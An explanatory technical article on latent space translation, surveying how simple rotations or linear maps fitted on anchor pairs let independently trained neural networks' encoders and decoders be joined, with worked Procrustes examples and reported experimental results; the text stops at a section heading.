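# Latent space translation: connecting independently trained neural networks with simple maps

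## Why separately trained networks cannot read each other's representations

A neural network processes an input in successive layers, each of which produces a vector (a list of numbers). A layer's vectors lie in its latent space, also called its representation space. Latent space translation converts the vectors of one trained network into those of another with a simple map, often little more than a rotation. When the conversion works, an engineer can join the first part of one network to the last part of another without retraining either.

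The first part, the encoder, turns an input into a latent vector, and the last part, the decoder, turns that vector into an output. The split between them can be at any layer. In an image classifier, the decoder may be just the final layer, which assigns a label such as "cat". In an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input, the encoder compresses a picture into a latent vector and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it.

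Two networks can need a conversion between their representations even when they share a design and training images. In the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) compared five training runs of one autoencoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The runs differed only in chance elements such as the random starting weights. The latent vectors have too many coordinates to plot directly, so Maiorca used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points spread out most, and plotted the vectors along those directions. Analysing each space separately gave five nearly identical plots, with the same clusters of digits in the same arrangement. When Maiorca applied the first space's directions to the other four, the clusters no longer lined up. The same image of a seven has unrelated coordinates in each network, although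 its neighbours are much the same.

The similarity of those five plots is only suggestive, because a flat picture of a high-dimensional space can hide differences. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) had earlier avoided this problem by using an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space, which can be plotted directly. Repeated trainings gave layouts that matched up to a near-isometry, a transformation that almost preserves distances. The mismatch in coordinates still prevents one network from correctly decoding another's vectors. In the same paper, feeding one training's vectors into another training's decoder raised the reconstruction error on MNIST about 150-fold.

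### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, and the loss usually depends only on the output. Many different latent spaces lead to the same output. Suppose the encoder produces a vector z, and the decoder begins by computing Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a fixed vector. Pick any rotation R. Change the encoder so that it produces Rz, and change the decoder's first matrix from W to WRᵀ, where Rᵀ, the transpose of R, is the rotation that undoes R. The decoder now computes

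WRᵀ(Rz) + b = Wz + b,

exactly as before. The output is the same for every input, so the loss is the same too, yet the coordinates of the latent vectors have changed. There are infinitely many rotations to choose from, and the loss gives no reason to end training at one of them and not another. The starting weights and the order of the training examples decide it.

The cancellation also works with any invertible matrix in place of R, including matrices that stretch or shear the space. But many training setups penalize the sum of the squared weights. Stretching generally changes that penalty and rotation doesn't, which is some reason to expect rotations to account for much of the difference between runs.

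The algebra requires a layer whose output passes to the next without a nonlinear step in between. Many networks set negative coordinates to zero between layers, and a general rotation does not cancel across that step, though a reordering of the coordinates does. More importantly, the algebra shows only that two equally good networks could differ by a rotation. Two real training runs might instead arrange the data so differently that no rotation would align them. Only experiments can settle this, and the first ones came from machine translation.

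### Word vectors and stitched networks

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained word vectors separately on English and Spanish text. Such vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together. The vectors for "one" to "five" were arranged in much the same way as those for "uno" to "cinco". So the researchers took the 5,000 most frequent English words and their Spanish translations, and fitted a matrix that mapped each English vector as close as possible to its Spanish counterpart. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and found the Spanish word with the closest vector. On the next 1,000 words, using vectors trained on billions of words of news text, the correct translation ranked first 53% of the time and in the top five 75% of the time. The paper's headline figure of almost 90%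 applies only to roughly half of the words, those with the highest confidence scores.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, noticed that this method was inconsistent because it fitted the matrix by straight-line distance but looked words up by angle. They rescaled all word vectors to length one and required the map to be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles. The correct Spanish word then came first 39–41% of the time, against 21–35% for their reproduction of the unrestricted matrix on the same, smaller body of text. They changed the vectors and the map together, so the gain can't be attributed to the orthogonal map alone. Still, accuracy did not fall with the more restricted map, which fits the idea that the two spaces differ mainly by a rotation.

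A small word-vector model produces only vectors, but in a deep network the later layers must also be able to use the converted vectors. Stitching joins the encoder of one network to the decoder of another. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, replacing the first layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with those of other networks. When the parts were joined directly, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of images. They then inserted a linear stitching layer and trained it on labelled images, keeping the original layers frozen. When the donor network had been trained on the same photographs, the error fell to between 43% and 50%, depending on the depth of the cut, compared with 43% for AlexNet itself. When the donor had been trained to recognise scenes instead of objects, the hybrid did as well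 at the first layer but had 65% error at the fifth. Deeper layers are harder to exchange because they are more specialised to their task.

A sufficiently flexible stitching layer could learn the task by itself, which makes success with a trained layer hard to interpret. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) therefore kept the layer simple and ran a control in which the first part was an untrained network with random weights. That hybrid performed badly, especially when the cut was deep. They also pointed out that a stitching layer is necessary even between two networks that are identical except for the order of their neurons, because connecting them directly fails.

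In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of obtaining the layer that connects two networks. One trains the layer through the decoder, adjusting it until the final output is right. The other, direct matching, ignores the output and finds the map that brings the first network's vectors closest to the second's. They tested both on pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture and different random starting weights. For direct matching, they used an unrestricted linear map and also Procrustes analysis, which finds the best orthogonal map. On later layers, the orthogonal map was as accurate as the unrestricted one. But direct matching did clearly worse than training through the decoder, and on several layers its accuracy collapsed. A decoder may produce different outputs from two sets of vectors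 even when the average distance between them is small, because the remaining error may lie in the few directions that affect its output.

### Relative representations

Stitching layers trained through the decoder need task data and a fresh round of training for every pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and their co-authors looked for a way to do without the layer. If separately trained spaces differ by a rotation, then coordinates are the wrong thing to compare, and angles are the right one. Moschella and colleagues choose a fixed set of data points, the anchors, and describe every other point by its similarity to each of them. With encoder E and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the relative representation of an input x is

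r(x) = ( cos(E(x), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(x), E(aₖ)) ),

where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Suppose a network with a two-dimensional latent space places two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an input at (3, 4). The input's vector has length 5, so its cosines to the anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, and its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a second network has the same space rotated a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the input is at (−4, 3). The cosines are still 3/5 and 4/5. Doubling every vector would also leave them unchanged, but shifting the whole space would not. For example, adding (1, 1) to every point in the first network changes the relative representation to roughly (0.91, 0.98). Moschella and colleagues reply that networks commonly include normalisation steps that centre the latent space, which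 removes most such shifts.

The new vector has one entry per anchor, whatever the dimension of the original space, so networks with 512 and 2,048 latent coordinates become comparable. The networks can also take different kinds of input, as long as there are pairs of examples that stand for the same thing, such as a review and its translation, or a photo and the article it illustrates. One network encodes the first member of each pair and the other encodes the second. The paper calls these pairs parallel anchors, and later work in this line relies on them.

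In real spaces, the angles match only approximately, unlike in the quarter-turn example. Moschella and colleagues took two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which come from different training texts, and rewrote about 20,000 shared words relative to 300 random anchors. Beforehand, a word's vectors in the two sets had nothing in common. Afterwards, their average cosine similarity was 0.86, and the closest match to a word in the other set was usually the word itself. The lists of each word's ten nearest neighbours agreed far less well, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.39, where 1 means identical.

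Relative coordinates let Moschella and colleagues stitch networks together without a stitching layer. In one test, they trained a classifier on English product reviews, in relative coordinates, to tell good ratings from bad. They then gave it Spanish reviews from a separate Spanish language model, using translated reviews as anchors. The classifier scored 83 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 44 using the raw Spanish vectors and 90 on English. They called the procedure zero-shot stitching because it requires no training after the parts are joined.

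A decoder built for a network's original coordinates cannot take relative coordinates, which are lists of cosines, as input, so someone has to train a new decoder on them at least once. The new decoder then works with any encoder for which matching anchors exist. But a person who has downloaded a finished classifier, perhaps without its training data, cannot use it this way. Using relative coordinates may also reduce quality. In the MNIST autoencoders, the relative version had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the ordinary one even before stitching, although the two were about equal on most of the classification tasks.

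### Mapping one space directly into the other

Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, removed the need for a new decoder. If two spaces differ by a simple transformation, one can estimate that transformation instead of designing coordinates that ignore it. They run the anchors through both encoders, which gives two lists of vectors in matching order, and fit a map T that carries each vector of the first list as close as possible to its partner in the second. A new input x then passes through the first encoder E₁, the map, and the second network's existing decoder D₂:

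output = D₂(T(E₁(x))).

Neither network changes. T can be any affine map, so it can stretch, shear and shift the representations, and it need not preserve angles.

Mikolov and colleagues had already fitted a matrix on paired points for words, and the direct matching of Csiszárik and colleagues works the same way. According to *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), most earlier work with Procrustes analysis had aligned spaces from a single architecture. The 2023 paper applied the procedure across different architectures, spaces of different dimension, and between text and images. In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, a workshop paper from the same year, Lähner and Moeller independently proposed fitting the map directly and found that an unrestricted linear map worked better than a rigid one on image autoencoders.

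Relative representations still have one advantage over direct translation, which is that all networks share a single space. Direct translation needs a map for each ordered pair, so ten networks need up to ninety maps, though each takes little compute to fit. A follow-up from the same group, *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024), combines the two approaches by converting relative coordinates back into the target network's original coordinates, which its existing decoder can use.

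"Zero-shot" usually describes a model that handles a task or category for which it had no training examples. In Maiorca and colleagues it means that neither the encoder nor the decoder receives any further training once they are joined. The decoder has already had ordinary supervised training on the task, in its own latent space. For the classification experiments, the researchers trained a decoder on top of each frozen encoder, using labelled examples from the dataset in question. Joining the networks also requires data, because the map is fitted to anchors, typically about as many as the latent space has dimensions. This meant 1,000 pairs for the autoencoders and 2,000 for the experiments that joined text to images. Someone has to know which items form a pair, such as which photo belongs to which article. But fitting the map takes no class labels and doesn't use the decoder, unlike training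 the stitching layers of Lenc and Vedaldi.

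## How to fit a translation from anchor points

Fitting a translation takes two trained encoders, a set of anchors and a few lines of linear algebra. Maiorca and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose the anchors, usually at random from the data, and encode them. Stack the source vectors as the rows of a matrix A and the target vectors as the rows of a matrix B, in the same order.
2. If one space has fewer dimensions, append zeros to its vectors until the lengths of the lists match. This changes no distance or angle.
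3. Apply standard scaling. In each space, subtract from every coordinate its mean over the anchors and divide by its standard deviation. Keep these statistics. (A padded coordinate is always zero, so skip the division there.)
4. Fit the map from the scaled A to the scaled B.
5. To translate a new input, encode it with the source encoder, pad and scale it with the source statistics, and apply the map. Then undo the target's scaling: multiply by the target's standard deviations, add its means, and drop any padded coordinates.
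6. Feed the result to the target's decoder.

For a map given by a matrix R, with x as a row vector, the whole translation is

T(x) = ((x − μ_A) / σ_A) R · σ_B + μ_B,

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations from step 3, and the division and the multiplication by σ work coordinate by coordinate. Leaving out the last two operations is an easy mistake, and it hands the decoder vectors on a scale it was never trained on.

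Randomly chosen anchors can include near-duplicates and miss regions of the data. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) learned better anchors in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*. Each learned anchor is a weighted average of many data points, with the same weights in every space, so some of the noise in individual pairs cancels out. They also replaced cosine similarity with another measure. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the two changes together raised one stitched classifier's F1 score from 57 to 79, compared with 82 without stitching. The experiments used relative representations, so it is unclear how much learned anchors would improve a directly fitted map.

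### Four ways to fit the map

Maiorca and colleagues compared four fits, which differ in what the map may do and in how they find it.

| Fit | Permitted map | Method | Free numbers in 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | any matrix, plus a fixed vector | gradient descent | 590,592 |
| Linear | any matrix | least squares | 589,824 |
| Linear, then orthogonal | rotation, possibly with a reflection | least squares, then the nearest orthogonal matrix | 294,528 |
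| Orthogonal | rotation, possibly with a reflection | Procrustes analysis | 294,528 |

Least squares and Procrustes analysis have closed-form solutions, while gradient descent approaches its solution in many small steps. After standard scaling, both sets of anchors have mean zero, so the best fixed vector to add is zero. If gradient descent minimises squared distance, as is usual, the affine and linear fits therefore have the same optimal matrix, and any large difference between them must come from how they are computed.

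The two orthogonal fits can also give different results. The one that starts from least squares finds the rotation closest to the least-squares matrix rather than the one with the smallest error on the anchors, so faults in that matrix can carry over to the rotation.

### The Procrustes solution

Procrustes analysis minimises ‖AR − B‖ over all orthogonal matrices R, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating A leaves its size unchanged, so expanding the square gives

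‖AR − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(RᵀAᵀB).

Only the last term depends on R. The trace, tr, adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it equals the sum of the dot products between the rotated anchors and their partners. The task is to make this sum as large as possible.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. Applying it to AᵀB turns the trace into tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is itself orthogonal, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix. That gives

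R = UVᵀ.

A case with four anchors in two dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Let the source anchors be (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their targets (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both sets already have mean zero, and for now there is no scaling. Writing matrices row by row,

AᵀB = [[0, 8], [−2, 0]].

This factors into U = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], Σ = [[8, 0], [0, 2]] and Vᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. Multiplying U by Vᵀ gives R = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], a quarter-turn anticlockwise. R maps all four anchors exactly onto their targets and maps a new point (1, 1) to (−1, 1).

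The formula depends on whether vectors are rows or columns. For column vectors, which the matrix multiplies from the left, the solution is the transpose, VUᵀ. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) stores vectors as rows but prints VUᵀ. In the example, using VUᵀ would turn the points clockwise and send (1, 1) to (1, −1). A quick test is to translate the anchors and check that they land near their targets.

### What scaling changes

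If the last two targets are instead (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and the other targets stay the same, Procrustes analysis returns the same quarter-turn. It puts the last two anchors at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each one unit short of its target. No rotation can do better, because the second source coordinate must double. The linear map [[0, 1], [−2, 0]] fits exactly and sends (1, 1) to (−2, 1).

Standard scaling makes the rotation fit again. The two source coordinates have standard deviations √2 and 1/√2, and both target coordinates have √2. After each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation, every anchor in both spaces lies at distance √2 from the origin, and the quarter-turn maps the source anchors exactly onto the target anchors. The point (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 1.41) after scaling and (−1.41, 0.71) after the turn. Undoing the target's scaling gives (−2, 1), the same answer as the linear map.

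"Orthogonal after standard scaling" describes a wider class of maps than rotations. The complete translation can stretch the source along its original axes, rotate it, and then stretch it again along the target's axes. A good score for the orthogonal fit therefore doesn't mean that the two spaces have the same distances and angles.

Scaling each coordinate by its standard deviation can correct stretching only along the axes. Suppose the source points are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the target doubles the first two and keeps the others. Both target coordinates then have the same standard deviation, so scaling shrinks them equally and the stretch along the diagonal remains. Whitening would remove this stretch because it also removes the correlations between coordinates. Svendsen and colleagues base their similarity measure on whitening. If two spaces differ by an invertible affine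 map, whitening both leaves only an orthogonal difference. But whitening requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix, which is unreliable when there are few anchors.

The other common preparation is to divide each vector by its own length, as relative representations do implicitly. This step can't be undone for a new input, because the length its vector would have had in the target space is unknown. The decoder therefore has to work without the length.

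Classifiers can often tolerate translated vectors of the wrong length. A typical final layer computes a score for each class, Wx + b, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying x by a positive number α changes the scores to αWx + b. If b is zero, the ranking of the classes stays the same and only the confidence changes. If b is not zero, the prediction can change. Suppose Wx gives two classes scores of 2 and 1, and b adds 0 and 0.5. The first class has the higher score, 2 against 1.5, but shrinking x tenfold gives it the lower score, 0.2 against 0.6. Rescaling the translated vectors to the average length in the target space is therefore a sensible precaution.

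Maiorca and colleagues tested this tolerance by giving small classifiers vectors of many different lengths. Classifiers with a standard activation function, ReLU or tanh, were largely unaffected, but one with a cosine activation worked only at certain lengths, including the average length of its training vectors. An image decoder doesn't choose a highest-scoring class as a classifier does, so a wrong length can alter every pixel. For some of their autoencoders, the researchers avoided this problem by training decoders that normalise their own input.

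The choice between the two preparations mattered mostly for the linear fit. Switching from standard scaling to unit length lowered the accuracy of linearly stitched classifiers from 0.74 to 0.44 on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, and from 0.89 to 0.61 on MNIST. With the affine and orthogonal fits, accuracy changed by at most 0.06 on any dataset. In the later thesis, Maiorca attributes this sensitivity to the linear translation. In the 2023 paper, the researchers had taken the comparison as a sign that text models store information in vector lengths, but accuracy fell almost as much on MNIST's images as on TREC.

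### How many anchors

Most of the encoders in these experiments produce 768-dimensional vectors. A linear map between two such spaces has 768 × 768 = 589,824 free parameters. Each anchor supplies 768 target values, so 768 anchors supply as many values as the map has parameters. An orthogonal map has 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters, about half as many.

In Maiorca's thesis, the orthogonal fit had the highest median accuracy for classifiers of CIFAR-100 photographs when there were about 300 anchors or more. The linear fit's accuracy dropped sharply at around 700 to 800 anchors, then recovered with more anchors.

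Adding anchors can make the fit worse, probably because the map overfits when the number of anchors equals the number of dimensions, though the thesis does not offer this explanation. With fewer anchors, many matrices fit them perfectly, and standard least-squares software picks the one with the smallest norm. With many more, no matrix fits perfectly, and the errors in individual pairs average out. When the two numbers are about equal, essentially one matrix fits perfectly, and it has to reproduce every error. Suppose the anchors vary by only 0.01 along some direction in the source space, while their targets contain errors of 0.1. An exact fit must then magnify that direction tenfold, and a new input one unit out along it lands ten units from where it should. Restricting the map to a rotation prevents this, because a rotation can't magnify any direction.

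Maiorca and colleagues' 2023 results with autoencoders fit this explanation. In one experiment, they stitched MNIST autoencoders with latent spaces of 250 and 500 dimensions, using 500 anchors, so the larger source spaces had as many dimensions as there were anchors. The cosine similarity between each translated vector and the target encoder's own vector for the same image averaged 0.64 for the linear fit, 0.91 for the orthogonal and 0.95 for the affine. The affine fit had at least as much freedom as the linear one, so freedom alone can't explain the linear fit's low score. The affine fit was found by gradient descent, which probably stopped before it had reproduced the errors. Replacing the linear matrix with the nearest orthogonal one raised its average to 0.87, which suggests that the linear matrix rotated the space roughly correctly but stretched it badly.

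The paper's other comparisons usually use about one anchor per dimension, which is close to the worst choice for plain least squares, so they may understate what a linear map can do. Someone who needs a linear map should use several times as many anchors as dimensions, or add a penalty on large matrix entries (ridge regression), which the 2023 comparison did not include.

The orthogonal fit has its own weakness when there are fewer anchors than dimensions, because Procrustes analysis arbitrarily pairs the directions that the anchors don't cover. It still did well with 300 anchors in mostly 768-dimensional spaces, which suggests that the uncovered directions carried little of the information the classifiers used. With five or ten anchors, however, almost all directions are uncovered.

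### Starting from a handful of pairs

One remedy is to use the few known pairs to guess many more and fit the map on the enlarged set. Latent functional maps, which Fumero, Pegoraro and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Maiorca's thesis also describes, do this by comparing the overall shapes of the two spaces. The researchers take 3,000 points in each space and connect each point to its 300 nearest neighbours. From each graph they compute 50 smooth functions, whose values change slowly from neighbour to neighbour. Any other smooth function on the points is approximately a weighted sum of these 50.

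Each anchor defines such a function in both spaces, which gives every point's distance from that anchor. The researchers look for a 50 × 50 matrix that converts the weights of each anchor's distance function in the first space into the weights of the same anchor's function in the second. The matrix has only 2,500 entries, so a few anchors and some general constraints on its form can determine it. The matrix gives a match for all 3,000 points, and Procrustes analysis on those matches gives the final map.

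With 5 or 10 anchors, this method did better on every dataset tested than Procrustes analysis using the anchors alone. Its advantage disappears with more anchors, because using 50 patterns limits how finely it can describe the spaces. Plain Procrustes caught up at 50 or more anchors on AG News, a set of news articles, and at 500 on CIFAR-100. The method can also use class labels in place of anchors.

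Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, use the decoder to measure the distance from a point to an anchor. They move between the two in a straight line in small steps, decode the vector at each step, and add up how much the output changes. This total should be roughly the same for two autoencoders that reproduce the same pictures, even if one latent space is a distorted version of the other. Starting from five anchors, they matched 10,000 test images across two autoencoders and fitted a linear map on the matches. The stitched autoencoders reproduced images almost perfectly, while maps fitted on the five anchors alone gave poor pictures.

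The method needs access to a decoder and must run it many times for each point. It also becomes less accurate where the latent space is strongly curved. Five anchors were enough only for autoencoders. For large pretrained image encoders, the researchers used 500 or 1,000 anchors and trained a decoder on top of each encoder to measure the distances.

### Fitting without any pairs

If two clouds of points have the same distinctive shape, it may be possible to rotate one onto the other without knowing which points correspond. This fails in the four-anchor example because rotating the source points by 180 degrees gives the same four points, so the correct map can't be distinguished from its opposite without the pairing. Real data is less symmetrical, so this ambiguity is less likely to arise.

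Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, scale all vectors to length one and start from a random orthogonal matrix. They adjust the matrix to increase a score that is high when many rotated source points lie at a small angle from target points. The cutoff for a small angle is loose at first, which aligns the two point clouds roughly, and then tightens. Many runs end in a wrong alignment, so they ran the method 50 times per dataset and kept the run with the highest score. Runs with high scores tended to have high stitching accuracy, so a user can discard failed runs without labels.

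For pairs of identical image classifiers, the stitched networks reached 96.6% accuracy on MNIST, 72.8% on the ten-class CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on CIFAR-100. Procrustes analysis with all 1,024 pairs reached 96.8%, 73.5% and 34.5%. But both networks had encoded the same 1,024 images, and the researchers withheld only the pairing. Two sets of encodings made from different images would match less exactly. Finding a decent alignment took about an hour, and small changes in the settings could ruin it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues often still needed anchors for word vectors and for CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions.

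Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, had already dealt with the harder case, in which the two models encode different texts. They were concerned about security, because a thief with a stolen database of text vectors, but no access to the model that produced them, might translate the vectors into the space of a familiar model and recover some of the content. Their method, vec2vec, trains a neural network as the translator instead of fitting a matrix. It also trains a second network to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and trains the translator to produce vectors that the second network classifies as genuine. Additional loss terms penalize the translator if a vector translated there and back doesn't return to its starting point, or if translation changes the similarities between vectors.

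Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two separate sets of a million passages, drawn from web queries and Wikipedia answers. Between text models with different underlying architectures, the correct vector ranked first among 8,192 candidates at least 82% of the time. Without translation, accuracy was 0%. With 50,000 vectors from the source model instead of a million, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 92% to 81%, and with 10,000 it fell to 1%. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. Translation to and from CLIP was much less accurate, with the correct vector ranking first between 0% and 72% of the time.

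Dar returned to a single matrix and got results as good as vec2vec's or better, using 60,000 vectors and an ordinary processor. The method groups the vectors in each space into clusters, then matches clusters across the spaces by comparing each cluster's similarities to the others in its own space. The matched cluster centres serve as anchors for relative representations, which are used to find a rough partner for each vector. Procrustes analysis fits a first map to these pairs. The method then translates the vectors, finds new partners among their nearest neighbours, and refits the map, repeating these steps 50 to 100 times. The final matrix is a running average of orthogonal matrices, so it is only approximately a rotation.

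Dar trained on texts from one source, as did Jha and colleagues, so the two clouds of vectors had similar shapes from the start. A translator trained this way can be much less reliable on other material. When Jha and colleagues applied theirs to medical records, the correct vector ranked first only 1% of the time for some pairs of models, but every time for others.

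## How well the stitched models worked

The 2023 experiments used encoders that other groups had published between 2018 and 2021. They included BERT and related models for text, vision transformers for images, and CLIP for both, and all were small by current standards. For each dataset, Maiorca and colleagues trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on each frozen encoder's vectors, tested it on vectors translated from the other encoders, and averaged the accuracy over all pairs.

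### Classification across architectures

In the table, "unstitched" means a classifier working with its own encoder, which is the upper baseline, and "untranslated" means a classifier that receives another encoder's raw vectors, which is the lower baseline.

| Dataset | Task | Unstitched | Untranslated | Relative representations | Orthogonal map | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photos, 10 classes | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
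| CIFAR-100 | photos, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| TREC | questions, by type | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia | encyclopedia entries, by subject | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| IMDB | film reviews, positive or negative | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

On CIFAR-100, the orthogonal map reached 0.71 out of a possible 0.76, while relative representations reached only 0.30. The comparison has no unstitched score for classifiers trained on relative coordinates, so part of the shortfall may come from the coordinates rather than the stitching. Converting relative coordinates back into the target's original coordinates does better, reaching 0.62 out of a possible 0.82 on CIFAR-100 in Maiorca's thesis, though with a different selection of encoders.

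Untranslated vectors averaged 0.07, slightly above the 0.01 expected from random guessing among 100 classes. The standard deviation was 0.21, so a few individual scores must have been high. The most likely cause is a pair of vision transformers in the set that share a design but take images of different sizes, since such versions often start from the same pretrained weights. With the selection of encoders in the thesis, untranslated vectors scored exactly 0.01. A pair with shared weights is easy to translate, so it would also slightly raise the averages for the maps.

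Maiorca and colleagues called the accuracy losses from stitching negligible, which is fair for CIFAR-10. The largest loss, which Maiorca later put at 0.12, was on DBpedia, where the error rate rose from 22% to 34%. Few users would consider that negligible. The small loss on IMDB means little, because the unstitched classifiers reached an accuracy of only 0.61 on a two-way task, where guessing gives 0.50. A similar problem arose on TREC when the researchers replaced the linear classifiers with small neural networks. The orthogonal map caused no loss, but the networks themselves had an accuracy of only 0.41.

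Since the orthogonal map did about as well as the affine one, Maiorca and colleagues concluded that these encoders' spaces differ mostly by a rotation. They also noted that replacing the least-squares matrix with the nearest orthogonal one usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The thesis lists two exceptions, TREC (from 0.74 to 0.57) and MNIST (from 0.89 to 0.81). Both the pattern and the exceptions are weak evidence, because least squares is unreliable with about one anchor per dimension. Classification is also an easy test of a translation. A linear classifier uses only the directions that separate its classes, so the map can get the rest of the space wrong without affecting the score.

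### Text into image classifiers, and the reverse

Maiorca and colleagues tested translation between text and images on N24News, a collection of news articles with photos, sorted by news section. They trained a classifier on each text and image encoder to predict the section, and fitted orthogonal maps on 2,000 articles paired with their photos. Stitching worked in both directions, though three text encoders (BERT-cased, RoBERTa and XLM-R) were better sources than the image encoders. Some classifiers trained on photos were more accurate when given translated articles instead.

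An image classifier can improve in this way because the boundaries it learns may be more reliable than the photos it classifies. A photo of someone at a lectern could belong to politics, business or sport, so its vector may fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Over thousands of training photos, such errors partly cancel, and the boundaries end up roughly where the sections divide. The article names the election or the match, so its translated vector lands well inside the right region.

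Maiorca and colleagues attributed the text encoders' strength to their pretraining, which covers a broader range of material than the image encoders' does. In the thesis, this is only a possible reason. A simpler possibility is that an article's text indicates its section better than its photo does, whatever the encoder. Either explanation would account for the N24News result. Testing on a dataset whose pictures are more informative than its text, such as bird photos with vague captions, could distinguish between them.

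Including CLIP could make the result less surprising, because its text and image encoders were trained together. The paper's overall list of encoders includes both, but the description of the news experiment mentions only unnamed "uni-modal encoders", which would exclude CLIP. Even if the experiment included CLIP, the result doesn't depend on its text encoder, because the three text encoders that did best were trained on text alone.

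An article and its photo often share little beyond their topic, so a map fitted on such pairs can match topics while missing most other detail. Matching topics is enough to sort news into sections.

### Rebuilding images

An image decoder is a stricter test than a classifier because it uses far more of the latent vector. Maiorca and colleagues trained two autoencoders of the same design on each of four image collections. Each pair differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images. The latent spaces had 500 dimensions, and the researchers fitted the maps on 1,000 anchors.

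Without translation, the two networks' vectors for the same MNIST image had an average cosine similarity of 0.09. Applying the orthogonal map to the first network's vectors raised the average to 0.90, and the affine map raised it to 0.94. Either map cut the reconstruction error from 0.14 to 0.02, and the pictures looked much alike.

The affine map had the higher cosine on all four collections, by 0.02 to 0.04. Maiorca and colleagues concluded that the latent spaces of these autoencoders differ by more than a rotation, which agrees with Lähner and Moeller's result. The affine map doesn't capture the whole difference either, since a cosine of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees.

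The design of the networks partly determines how much their spaces differ beyond a rotation. With the decoders that normalise the length of their input, the cosines on MNIST rose to 0.97 for the orthogonal map and 0.99 for the affine one. On CIFAR-10, both reached 0.99. When a decoder ignores length, training doesn't push the encoder toward particular lengths, so lengths may have been part of what the rotation could not match.

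### One rotation for images and text

In the news experiment, the map had to connect text to images. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared pairs of models that each handle both text and images. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. The researchers fitted a rotation between two models on images alone, then applied the same rotation to text.

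A map fitted to images was not guaranteed to work on text. Within each model, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, and many maps that give the same results on images give different results on text. The researchers compared OpenAI's CLIP with three other models: a CLIP trained on a public dataset called LAION-400M, Google's SigLIP, and Meta's FLAVA. Before fitting the map, they subtracted each model's average image vector, and after the rotation they added the target model's average back. For text, they used the average text vectors in the same way.

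On photos of cat and dog breeds, the rotation raised the cosine between an image's vector and the target model's own vector for that image from near zero to about 0.8–0.9. It also sharply raised the cosine for text, although it had never been fitted to text. A rotation fitted on the pet photos raised the text cosine on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, and one fitted on Caltech-101 raised it on the pet dataset.

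The cosines somewhat overstate the success. If a model's text vectors all lie close to their average, adding that average brings any translated vector close to them, even if the rotation is useless. Retrieval is better evidence because it measures whether the nearest vector in the target model belongs to the right class, and a shared average doesn't help distinguish classes. Gupta and colleagues found that the rotation clearly improved retrieval for text, and that leaving out the averages barely affected it.

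They also fitted the rotation on only some of the breeds, and accuracy on the remaining breeds levelled off once the fit included 10 to 15 breeds. They measured this accuracy by translating both the images and the class descriptions and matching them with each other. A rotation preserves the angle between any two vectors, so without the averages this score would equal the source model's own accuracy for any rotation, even a random one. With the averages, the score depends on the fit, but only weakly. For combining two models, a more relevant measure is how well translated images match the target's own text vectors, which the researchers also measured.

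Two less constrained maps, an unrestricted linear map and a small neural network, gave higher cosines than the rotation on images but lower cosines on text. The theorem in the same paper helps explain why.

### Why the same rotation can serve both

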